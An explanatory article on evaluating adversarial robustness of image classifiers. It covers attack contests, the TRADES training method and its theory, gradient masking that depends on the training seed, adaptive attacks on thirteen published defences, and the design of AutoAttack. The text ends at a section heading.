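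In their study of the ICLR defences, which concerned published papers rather than contests, Athalye and colleagues wrote, however, that a compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries. The 2017 contest allowed none of these, and the 2018 contest allowed only queries. Athalye and colleagues also rejected artificial limits on an attacker's computation, such as allowing fewer than several thousand attack iterations. The same objection would apply to a search restricted to 1,000 queries.

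Their attacks also show that full access is still valuable when a defence masks its gradients. Masking stops a standard attack program, but a person who understands the defence can often design a way around it.

Supporters of the 2018 rules could reply that a query limit restricts access to the target model, not computation. JeromeR's eleven substitute models took a lot of computing to train, and none of it counted towards the 1,000 queries. Companies can charge for queries or block customers who send too many, so a limit can be realistic. Choosing the number is difficult because an attacker with several accounts can exceed a per-customer limit.

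In the organisers' follow-up, gradient-based attacks were still stronger than the best label-only attacks from the final, which somewhat supports the case for full access. Brendel and colleagues also warned operators not to consider their systems safe just because they withhold the model's internals or limit queries.

Four of the 2018 organisers (Brendel, Rauber, Kurakin and Papernot) joined Carlini and Athalye in writing the 2019 guidance, in which Carlini and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the defence. Such attacks are the right test for a claim about a model, but a company that wants to know how long its online service could withstand an outsider also needs a test with realistic queries.

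### What more access would change

The Robust Vision Benchmark, which started in August 2017, gave attack programs the gradients and confidence scores that the later contest withheld. Each of the three designs misses different weaknesses.

| Contest | What an attack program can use | What the ranking can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | Its own substitute models, with no answers from the target | Adversarial examples that are specific to the target |
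| Robust Vision Benchmark | The target's gradients and confidence scores | Adversarial examples that standard attacks can't find because the gradients are masked |
| Adversarial Vision Challenge 2018 | Up to 1,000 labels per image from the target, plus substitute models | Adversarial examples that take more queries to find |

A contest with gradient access would have quickly revealed the 2017 denoiser's weakness, because plain PGD was enough to defeat it. It might not have revealed the weakness of thermometer encoding, which Athalye and colleagues broke with an attack written specifically for it. A purely automatic contest can give programs white-box access, but it doesn't have a person design an adaptive attack against each defense.

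The benchmark also has the advantage of running continuously and accepting new attacks as well as new models. A contest with a closing date tests defences only against the attacks that exist by then.

### First among about 2,000 submissions

The best-known claim from the 2018 contest is in the abstract of *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, which reports that the TRADES entry won first place out of about 2,000 submissions and beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance.

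Brendel and colleagues list the same winner, which confirms the first place. The number of submissions also seems right, since AIcrowd's page for the robust model track shows the number 1,981, though without a label. But the track had only 352 participants, an average of five or six submissions each. The rules allowed five submissions a day for about 15 weeks, so four teams working at the limit could have produced 2,000. Many submissions were probably revisions of earlier ones, so beating 2,000 submissions is a much smaller achievement than beating 2,000 independent teams.

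The contest scored entries by a median, but the paper's chart of the six best entries shows mean distances. Neither the paper nor the organisers' chapter gives the official scores, so the entry's winning margin under the contest's own rule could have been larger or smaller than 11.41%.

Two decimal places also suggest more precision than a test of this size can provide. If the distances for a model vary from image to image by about as much as their mean, which is plausible when many of them are zero, the mean over 500 images has a standard error of about 4.5%. Both models were tested on the same images, which makes the comparison more reliable, so an advantage of about 11% is probably real.

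### When the median and the mean disagree

Suppose attacks on five images produce these smallest distances for two models:

- Model A: 0, 0, 3, 3, 3
- Model B: 2, 2, 2, 4, 5

Model A has a median of 3, which beats Model B's 2 by 50%, but Model B has a mean of 3, which beats Model A's 1.8 by 67%.

The two zeros mean that A mislabels two of the five images before anyone attacks it. The median ignores this, since it depends only on the third distance in order. Measured robust accuracy at several budgets gives a fuller picture:

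| L2 budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 0% | 40% |

B is better against small changes and very large ones, and A is better in between. The median is the budget at which accuracy falls below 50%. The mean is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, which is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for A and 1 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 3 for B.

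Both summaries are correct, but a mean can rise just because a model is very hard to fool on a few images. A user who cares about changes too small to notice would choose B, even though A wins under the contest's rule. The curve would let readers choose the budget that matters to them.

### How a stronger attack can reverse a ranking

Both models' scores are only upper bounds, so the true ranking may differ from the measured one. Suppose someone runs a new attack on both models. It finds no shorter changes for B, but for A it finds changes of length 1 on two of the images where the old attacks needed 3. A's distances are now 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3, and its median falls from 3 to 1. B, still at 2, takes first place even though neither model has changed.

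TRADES, for example, has an adjustable weight on its robustness penalty. The TRADES paper, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, reports CIFAR-10 results for weights of 1 and 6, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031.

| Test | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.64% | 84.92% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 84.03% | 81.24% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.14% | 56.61% |

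Carlini and Wagner's attack, as run here, lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points. The model with the smaller penalty ranked higher under this attack, mainly because its clean accuracy was higher. PGD found far more adversarial examples within the same budget, which reversed the ranking.

Under a weak attack, defences with higher clean accuracy tend to score better. The 2018 attacks were much stronger for their setting, since teams had spent months improving them against the leading defences. But they still depended on good substitute models and efficient searches, so a defence could gain an advantage by differing from the substitutes that the leading teams happened to train. A later attacker with a closer substitute could then lower that defence's score more than its rivals' scores.

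### What the 2018 result supports

In the final, the Petuum-CMU entry had the highest median L2 distance against the five best untargeted attacks of November 2018. The test used 500 photographs in the classes of Tiny ImageNet and allowed at most 1,000 queries per image. Independent teams built most of the attacks and the organisers kept the images secret, so the result is stronger evidence than a similar figure from the inventors' own tests.

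Several broader claims do not follow from it:

- **Robustness to white-box attacks.** The winners' advantage over the baselines carried over only to a small extent.
- **Robustness in other norms.** The contest measured only L2 distance, so a model may do well in this ranking and still be vulnerable to tiny changes across many pixels.
- **Robustness on other data.** The runner-up's joint training of several networks looked promising on CIFAR-10 but added little on Tiny ImageNet. A ranking on 64 by 64 pixel images in 200 classes may change just as much on full ImageNet.
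- **Robustness to later attacks.** The best attacks improved substantially on the baselines in less than four months, and nothing suggests that progress stopped when the contest closed.
- **Superiority over all other defences.** The ranking covers only the classifiers that people entered. The rules also excluded randomised defences and anything that needed more than 40 milliseconds per image.

The result also applies to Petuum-CMU's whole entry rather than to its training method, TRADES, alone. The entry combined three networks of different sizes, and the contest did not test how much of the lead came from TRADES and how much from combining the networks. The CIFAR-10 experiments in the TRADES paper are more informative about the method, because they test single networks and give the attacker full access.

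## TRADES, the winning method, under later attacks

TRADES trains a network to classify clean images correctly and to give nearly the same output on slightly altered copies of them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* supports the method with two theorems and tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, who invented TRADES, released their code and trained models, so other researchers could attack the same networks. The CIFAR-10 result has held up well under later attacks. But Li and colleagues found in 2024 that the same training procedure sometimes produces a network with masked gradients, and that the random seed can determine whether it does.

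### Natural error and boundary error

An attacker can benefit from two kinds of image: those the model already gets wrong, and those it gets right but which lie within ε of a point where the label changes. Zhang and colleagues call the share of the former the natural error (100% minus clean accuracy) and the share of the latter the boundary error. Together they make up the robust error:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

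If a model mislabels 15 of 100 clean images, and an attacker could make it mislabel another 28, its robust error is 43% and its robust accuracy is 57%.

Lowering one of these errors can raise the other. In the paper's example, the input is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into stripes of width ε whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has no natural error. But every point lies within ε of the next stripe, so an attacker can change the classifier's answer at every point, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half of the points, but an attacker can't change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%. The example doesn't show how large this conflict is for photographs, where images of different classes are usually much further apart than ε.

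### The training objective

For two classes, the network gives a score f(x), whose sign is the predicted label. The correct label y is +1 or −1, and φ is a loss such as the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). TRADES minimises

average over (x, y) of [ φ(f(x) · y) + max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ(f(x) · f(x′)/λ) ]

The first term penalises wrong or low-confidence answers on clean images. In the second term, the product f(x) · f(x′) is negative whenever the altered image gets a different label from the clean one, which makes the hinge loss greater than 1. The constant λ controls the balance between the two terms.

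With more than two classes, the score becomes a list of probabilities. The usual implementation, which *SORA* (2026) describes, measures the difference between the two lists with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and multiplies it by a weight β = 1/λ:

loss = −ln p(correct class) + β · max over x′ of Σⱼ pⱼ · ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

Here p is the network's output on the clean image and q its output on the altered one. Suppose p is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with the first class correct, and q is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The loss on the clean image is 0.36 and the divergence is 0.21. With β = 1, the clean loss is larger than the penalty, but β = 6 raises the penalty to 1.25, well above the clean loss.

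The penalty does not use the correct label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images. But if the network mislabels a clean image, the penalty is lower when the network gives the image's altered copies the same wrong label.

Each round of training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and add a tiny amount of random noise to each.
2. Run PGD on each image for K steps, moving it in the direction that makes the network's output differ more from its output on the clean image.
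3. Compute the loss from the clean image and the image that PGD found, and update the weights.

Without the noise in step 1, PGD would never leave the starting point. The original and altered images would be identical there, so the divergence between their outputs would be at its minimum and its gradient would be zero.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ε = 0.031 and ten attack steps of 0.007. Those steps add up to 0.07, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 0.062, unlike the short attacks used in adversarial logit pairing. Both methods compare two outputs of the same network, but the training attack in logit pairing tries to raise the loss on the label, while the one in TRADES tries to raise the penalty itself.

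### What the theory bounds

The main theorem covers classifiers with two classes:

robust error − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess loss) + average over x of [ max over x′ of φ(f(x) · f(x′)/λ) ]

R* is the lowest natural error that any classifier can reach on the data. The excess loss is the average of φ(f(x) · y) minus the lowest average possible, and ψ⁻¹ converts it into a limit on the excess natural error. For the hinge loss, ψ⁻¹ changes nothing. The last term limits the boundary error, because each image whose label an attacker can flip adds at least 1 to the sum. A second theorem shows that for some data and some classifier the two sides of the bound are nearly equal, so no tighter bound of this form can hold in every case.

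The inequality justifies the form of the training objective but does not certify a trained network, because the last term contains an exact maximum and PGD can only find a value at or below that maximum. If PGD stops at 0.2 and the true maximum is 1.5, the computed right-hand side is too small and may fall below the true robust error. Gradient masking would cause this kind of underestimate. The theorem also concerns averages over all possible data rather than a finite set of images, and Zhang and colleagues describe their multi-class version as heuristic.

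The TRADES paper checked the bound on a network that separates handwritten ones from threes, with ε = 0.1. The two sides differed by less than 0.007. But the paper estimated the maximum on the right with 20 steps of PGD, and the robust error on the left also has to be estimated with an attack. A failed attack would have lowered both sides together, so the close match is weak evidence that the attack worked.

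*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) objects more broadly that replacing classification errors with a smoother loss, as most adversarial training does, removes any guarantee about the resulting classifier's robustness. It adds that the way TRADES approximates its divergence term makes the loss "non-calibrated", meaning that the network with the lowest loss need not be the one with the fewest errors. This weakens the theoretical argument for TRADES, but only tests can show whether its networks resist attacks.

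### The original experiments

The main test gave the attacker full access to a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with β = 6. Under PGD with ε = 0.031 and 20 steps of 0.003, the network kept 56.61% accuracy, against 47.04% for Madry and colleagues' adversarial training. No defence in the ICLR study had kept more than about 47%. Zhang and colleagues then extended PGD to 1,000 steps, the kind of extension that had broken the released logit-pairing model, and accuracy fell only to 56.43%.

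The advantage of TRADES depended on the dataset. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, TRADES and ordinary adversarial training had nearly the same accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, 96.07% and 96.01% respectively.

A smaller network, ResNet-18, showed the effect of the weight β on CIFAR-10:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

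Raising β from 1 to 5 cost 5.3 percentage points of clean accuracy and gained 6.0 points under attack.

The black-box experiments used 20-step transfer attacks. On adversarial images computed from an undefended network, TRADES had 87.60% accuracy and the adversarially trained network had 84.39%. When each defended network was attacked with images computed from the other, TRADES had 70.14% accuracy and the adversarially trained network had 66.00%. All of these figures are well above the white-box ones, as they should be if the white-box attack works.

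The transfer tests used the TRADES network with β = 1, whose accuracy under white-box PGD was only 49.14%, so they do not test the headline result for β = 6. In the last comparison, TRADES may have scored higher either because it is harder to attack or because images computed on a TRADES network transfer better and so lowered its rival's accuracy more. Zhang and colleagues reported that their models were better substitutes than undefended ones.

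### How much of the gain remained

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein tested about 50 published models with AutoAttack, which combines three gradient-based attacks with a black-box one. Accuracy under attack fell from 56.43% to 53.08% for the TRADES network with β = 6, and from 47.04% to 44.04% for the network of Madry and colleagues. The lead of TRADES therefore shrank only slightly, from 9.4 points to 9.0.

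The comparison is not perfectly matched. Following the original papers, Croce and Hein used a budget of 0.031 for TRADES and 8/255 (about 0.0314) for the adversarially trained network. Their copy of that network also differed slightly in clean accuracy from the one in the TRADES experiments. Neither difference is likely to account for the nine-point gap.

Splitting the robust error into natural error and boundary error shows where the advantage comes from. Natural error is one minus clean accuracy, and boundary error is the additional error the attack causes.

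| Network and attack | Natural error | Measured boundary error | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, PGD | 12.7% | 40.3% | 47.0% |
| TRADES, PGD | 15.1% | 28.3% | 56.6% |
| Adversarial training, AutoAttack | 12.9% | 43.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, AutoAttack | 15.1% | 31.8% | 53.1% |

TRADES mislabels about two more clean images in every hundred than the other network, but protects eleven or twelve more from attack. AutoAttack found new adversarial examples for about three in every hundred images on each network, so TRADES's advantage under attack stayed almost the same.

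AutoAttack's strongest gradient-based attack was also more effective than its black-box attack, as expected on a network with useful gradients. Run alone on the CIFAR-10 network, the gradient-based attack left 53.10% accuracy, and the black-box attack, Square Attack, left 59.43%.

On MNIST the order was reversed, with Square Attack reducing the accuracy of TRADES to 92.97%, slightly below the 93.58% of the best gradient-based attack. In *Square Attack* (2019), Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues had already lowered it to 92.58% in a longer run with 20,000 queries and 50 restarts per image. The best earlier result, from a white-box attack, was 93.33%. When a black-box attack beats gradient-based ones, it can be a sign of masking, but here the lead was under one point and the attacks used unequal amounts of computation. Square Attack also equalled or beat every gradient-based attack on the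 other eight MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, including that of Madry and colleagues, so the small failure of gradient attacks seems to come more from MNIST models in general than from TRADES.

TRADES's robustness held up better than its advantage over ordinary adversarial training. Leslie Rice and colleagues showed in 2020 that ordinary adversarial training does much better if it stops before the network overfits. Their network kept 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as TRADES, though it was larger than the TRADES network. Part of TRADES's nine-point lead may therefore have come from a weak baseline rather than the new loss.

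### Two seeds, two results

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In neural network training it determines the initial weights, the order of the images and any added noise. Researchers usually expect a change of seed to move accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point.

Li and colleagues trained networks with TRADES on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes, and kept every setting the same except the seed. They compared PGD with ten steps against AutoAttack:

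| Run | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.4% | 20.3% | 4.1 points |
| Unstable | 28.7% | 10.4% | 18.3 points |

PGD ranked the unstable network first by more than four points. AutoAttack put it at about half the accuracy of the regular one.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut the unstable network's accuracy to 12.2% on its own. For at least 16.5% of the test images, it found an adversarial example that PGD had missed despite having full access to the network. On the original CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack had been the weakest attack in AutoAttack. Li and colleagues concluded that the unstable network masks its gradients.

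The network had probably lost real robustness as well. AutoAttack gives only upper bounds, so its figures cannot prove which network is more robust, but this network's bound was 10.4%, compared with 20.3% for the regular one. If the two were equally robust and differed only in masking, AutoAttack should have given similar figures for both.

Researchers can easily select this kind of failure by accident, because they often train several networks and keep the one with the best PGD score on validation images, and masking raises that score. If one run in ten is masked and masked runs always score highest, someone who trains five networks and keeps the best has a 41% chance of picking a masked one. Testing with ten-step PGD makes this worse, because TRADES normally trains against a ten-step attack too.

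### When it happens

Li and colleagues repeated the training under different settings. Overestimated runs became more frequent with:

- a lower β, which gives the robustness penalty less weight
- smaller batches
- a higher learning rate, which makes each change to the weights larger
- more classes, as on CIFAR-100 compared with CIFAR-10.

Small batches and high learning rates both make training more erratic, which fits a failure that depends on chance. The effect of β is less obvious, since with a weaker penalty, defeating the attack reduces the training loss by less. But a weaker penalty also does less to keep the network's output steady around each image, and gradients are more likely to mislead an attack where the output changes sharply.

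These findings are consistent with the original CIFAR-10 model, which had ten classes and β = 6, holding up under later attacks. The original ResNet-18 results are also consistent with them. For every β from 0.4 to 5, Zhang and colleagues reported a spread across runs of less than 0.35 points in accuracy under PGD. A run with accuracy as inflated as that of the unstable CIFAR-100 run would probably have widened that spread. This evidence is indirect, however, because they did not run a black-box attack on those networks.

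### Measuring whether the attack converged

To find out what went wrong during training, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which Yisen Wang and colleagues had introduced in 2019. It estimates how much further the loss could rise from the point where an attack stopped, judging by the slope at that point. If x is the clean image, x′ the attack's result and g the gradient of the loss at x′, then for an L-infinity budget

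FOSC(x′) = max over z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ⟨z − x′, g⟩ = ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. A value of zero means that following the slope gives no further gain within the budget.

For example, an image might have two pixel values, a budget of 0.1 and a loss gradient of (3, −2). If the attack has changed the pixels by (0.1, −0.1), each has moved as far as the budget allows in the direction that increases the loss, and FOSC is 0.1 · 5 − (0.3 + 0.2) = 0. If it has changed them by (0.1, 0.1), the second pixel has moved in the direction that decreases the loss, and FOSC is 0.5 − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.4.

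PGD usually ends with a low FOSC on a smooth loss surface, but the value stays high on a jagged one, where the slope at the final point may have little to do with the slopes that led there. Li and colleagues found high values in the unstable runs. From these and other measurements of the gradients and the training attack, they concluded that the attack had stopped finding good maxima. When this happens, the penalty compares the clean image with a harmless altered one, which is the same weakness as in logit pairing.

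FOSC cannot rule out masking in general. The network with logits multiplied by 100, whose gradient rounded to zero, would have a FOSC of zero at the unaltered image even though an adversarial example lay within the budget. FOSC also grows with the scale of the gradient, so a threshold that suits one network may not suit another.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a later preprint that presents software for robustness tests, uses "FOSC" for a different quantity, the average L2 length of the loss gradient. A threshold set for one quantity does not apply to the other. In the two-pixel example, the gradient's length is about 3.6 at both stopping points, so it cannot be used to distinguish the finished attack from the unfinished one.

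### Adding noise when the measure rises

In some of the unstable runs, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack closed again partway through training without any change to the settings. Li and colleagues took this to suggest that a small disturbance might push a network out of the masked state. Their remedy is to monitor FOSC during training and add Gaussian noise to the input images whenever it passes a threshold. A network that has learned to stop the attack close to particular images then trains on slightly different ones.

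They also recommend safer settings, such as a higher β or larger batches, and retraining when a network turns out to be masked. The trainer can retrain without a theory of the cause, but has to test each finished network with an attack stronger than PGD to know when. The noise could make this testing unnecessary. Its success is weaker evidence for the explanation, since noise might stabilise training for other reasons.

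### Later use and partial checks

The settings that Li and colleagues warned about have remained in use. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of architectures and training methods, sets β to 1, the value at which Li and colleagues found the most masking. The stated reason is that ordinary adversarial training has no such weight, so tuning it would favour TRADES. The experiments use much larger images, so it is uncertain whether the same instability occurs there. *SORA* keeps β at 6, the value that the inventors of TRADES recommended for CIFAR-10.

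Talluri lists the stability of TRADES at its default settings among the field's unverified assumptions and cites Li and colleagues as evidence against it, but does not retrain TRADES to check. *MemLoss* (2025), which adds a new loss to TRADES, tests for masking on CIFAR-10. More PGD steps and restarts lowered accuracy only slightly, and the paper concludes that its model is free of obfuscated gradients. The test supports that conclusion for this model, but it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2024 result, which concerned how often different seeds fail and found fewer failures on CIFAR-10. A proper replication would train many networks from different seeds, at several values of β, and compare PGD with AutoAttack on each.

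The earlier study *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* found that TRADES and PGD-based adversarial training behave similarly on correctly labelled data, and that TRADES has more stable gradients when the labels are random. These findings are compatible with gradient masking. The experiments examined why training with random labels converges for one method and not the other, and training can converge smoothly even when the network's input gradients are useless to an attacker.

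Large differences between seeds also appear when robustness is measured without attacks. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) used mathematical proofs to measure robustness and found a gap of 83 percentage points between the best and worst of ten seeds. Proofs don't rely on gradients to find adversarial examples, so masking cannot explain this gap. The paper also cites earlier work in which ImageNet accuracy varied by only half a percentage point over 50 seeds. Together, these results suggest that robustness itself can depend far more on the seed than clean accuracy does.

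### The method and the trained network

Thermometer encoding blocks gradients by design, so every network that uses it has masked gradients. TRADES adds nothing to the finished network that blocks gradients, and its best-known CIFAR-10 model lost only about three points under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues' unstable runs don't change that model's score, but the score doesn't show that another network trained with the same code would be as robust.

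Both findings can therefore be true: TRADES often produces real robustness, but some networks trained with it have masked gradients. Evaluating the method requires results from several seeds under a strong attack, preferably with the worst run reported alongside the average. Showing that a particular network is robust still requires testing its own weights, even when the training code and settings match a published success.

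The contest entry classified images into 200 classes, and having more classes is one of the conditions under which Li and colleagues saw more masking. Its attackers saw only labels, so its win is not evidence of masking. The robustness of the CIFAR-10 model also does not establish how the entry's three networks would perform under AutoAttack.

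## Thirteen defences, AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

By 2020 most researchers proposing defences accepted that they should attack their own defences using full knowledge of how they worked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defence papers with such adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. Their co-authors were Wieland Brendel, an organiser of the Adversarial Vision Challenge, and Aleksander Madry, whose adversarial training had survived the ICLR study.

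"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" examined thirteen defences from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, each chosen to illustrate a different idea. Its attacks reduced the robustness of every defence well below the level its developers had claimed. Most of the defence papers had already reported adaptive attacks, but at least three had not. The developers of twelve defences agreed that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

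Researchers had often tested their new defences with attacks that had broken older ones, without adapting the attacks. Others had built attacks with so many parts that the search could not satisfy all of them at once. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers.

### A layer that keeps only the largest values

Xiao and colleagues designed a network to have useless gradients. Their k-winners-take-all layer (k-WTA) keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. If a layer's activations are 3.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.5 and k is 2, the output is 3.0, 2.1, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third activation to 2.2, the output jumps to 3.0, 0, 2.2 and 0. Jumps like this in every layer break the loss into very small pieces, and the gradient describes only the piece that contains the image.

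On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, Xiao and colleagues claimed 50.0% accuracy for a ResNet-18 that combined k-WTA with adversarial training, and 13.1% for one without adversarial training. They ran their gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, with no restarts. For their black-box test, they used transfer from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack.

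Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same design but different initial weights can differ greatly internally, so adversarial examples often fail to transfer from one to the other. They estimated that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such an attack leaves accuracy above 50%, so it could hardly have disproved a claim of 50.0%.

They first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the network's output around clean images and saw it flip between levels when the input changed by less than 0.1%.

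A staircase-shaped function still has an average slope over a wide enough area, so the final attack estimated that slope around the image. At each of 100 steps, it used 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255. The paper's text describes an estimate from the model's outputs alone, but the printed formula averages gradients. The attack reduced the accuracy of k-WTA to 0.16% with adversarial training and 0% without it. A ResNet-18 with adversarial training alone keeps over 40% accuracy at the same perturbation budget, so adding k-WTA had removed almost all of the protection from adversarial training.

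### A code with a numerical fault

Verma and Swami gave every class a codeword, a row of zeros and ones, and trained a separate network to output each digit. Suppose there are five networks, the codeword for a cat is 01101 and the codeword for a dog is 10011. If the networks output 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 for a picture of a cat, the last digit is wrong, but the cat's codeword is still the closest. An attacker would therefore have to fool several networks at once.

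Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure cannot be a correct measure of robustness, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model must then give every image the same label, which is correct for about a tenth of a test set with ten equal classes. Yet Verma and Swami thought their results ruled out gradient masking, because accuracy fell steeply as ε grew.

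The fault was in the code, which passed each network's raw score z through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The code then took a logarithm, applied a softmax, and took another logarithm to compute the loss. At z = 20, for example, the sigmoid is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to exactly 1, and the computed slope is 0.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares the scores directly. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, ran every search from five random starts, and counted an attack as successful if any of its 100 steps produced a misclassification, even if later steps reversed it. These changes brought accuracy below 5%.

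### Attack settings and attack goals

Pang and colleagues trained a group of networks to disagree about the wrong classes, and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. They tested the group with several attacks, but three were close variants of PGD, each with ten steps of size ε/10. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, with 250 steps to 10%, and with three attempts per image to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original, cut accuracy to 5%, and repeated runs cut it to 0%.

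Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one of the thirteen defences, by Yin and colleagues, to withstand attack. It uses a separate detector for each class, trained on adversarial examples. In one version, an ordinary classifier chooses a class, and that class's detector then accepts or rejects the image. Yin and colleagues wrote an attack for this design, but its second stage wasted part of the budget because it did not concentrate on the detector the attacker had to fool.

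Aiming the attack at one class at a time reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for this version, and from 55% to 37% for another version that also uses the detectors' scores to choose the class. Both results allow the detectors to wrongly reject 5% of clean images. Doubling the steps to 200 and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so some of the remaining robustness is probably real.

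### How AutoAttack sets its own step size

Poor step sizes, too few steps and badly chosen losses caused several of these errors. A program can correct for them without knowing anything about the defence, and Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to do this. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, they observed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidance could test a defence poorly, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that works without retuning for each defence.

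Their version of PGD, Auto-PGD, needs only a number of iterations, which AutoAttack fixes at 100. It works as follows:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range.
2. At each iteration, take a gradient step and mix in a quarter of the previous move, so that the search keeps some of its direction.
3. Stop to check progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
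4. Halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss so far has not improved and the last check left the step size alone.
5. After halving, go back to the best point found so far and continue from there.

For example, if 15 of the first 22 steps raised the loss, the success rate is 68% and the step size drops from 2ε to ε. The attack starts with large steps to explore the whole permitted region, then takes smaller ones to refine the best result.

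Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, the best fixed setting of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. Switching to a loss they had designed had a larger effect, reducing the average to 50.47% for PGD and 48.53% for Auto-PGD.

### The difference of logits ratio

That loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. Let z be the list of logits, z_y the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ the largest and third-largest logits. Then

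DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The attacker tries to increase the DLR, which is negative when the model classifies the input correctly and positive when it misclassifies it.

Take three classes with logits 5, 3 and 1, where the first class is correct, and multiply all of them by 100.

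| Logits | Gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | −0.133, 0.117, 0.016 | −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100 | 0, 0, 0 | −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100) = −0.5 |

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from that of the correct class. In the first row the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. In the second, they round to exactly 1, 0 and 0, so the gradient vanishes, as in the earlier example with a single input number. The multiplication does not change the DLR of any image, so it does not change the DLR's gradient with respect to the pixels either. If an attack moves the logits to 3, 4 and 1, the DLR rises to 1/3 and the model misclassifies the image.

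The choice of loss made a large difference for a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, which classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, because the gradient was zero for nearly every colour value. With a version of the DLR loss, accuracy fell to 41.16%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so their own test had avoided this problem.

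Carlini and Wagner's loss uses only the numerator of the DLR, so multiplying the logits also multiplies the loss. In Croce and Hein's comparison, it performed about as well as the DLR on most models. But on some models, accuracy under attack was up to 21 points higher with it than with the DLR, and it was never more than 5 points lower.

### Four attacks, counted image by image

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and once with a targeted form of the DLR, which aims at the nine most likely wrong classes in turn:

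Targeted DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Here z_t is the logit of the target class. The fourth-largest logit in the denominator keeps the ratio from becoming constant.

The third attack, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), looks for the smallest change to the input that causes an error. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat, moves towards it, and repeats from the new point. FAB uses gradients of the logits rather than of a loss, so it can work where attacks that use the cross-entropy loss fail.

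Square Attack is the black-box attack in AutoAttack. It changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change if it moves the model's scores closer to a misclassification. It can use up to 5,000 queries per image. Because it needs no gradient, it is useful against networks like k-WTA.

An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds, which is the rule that Goodfellow had recommended in 2018.

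### What the re-test found

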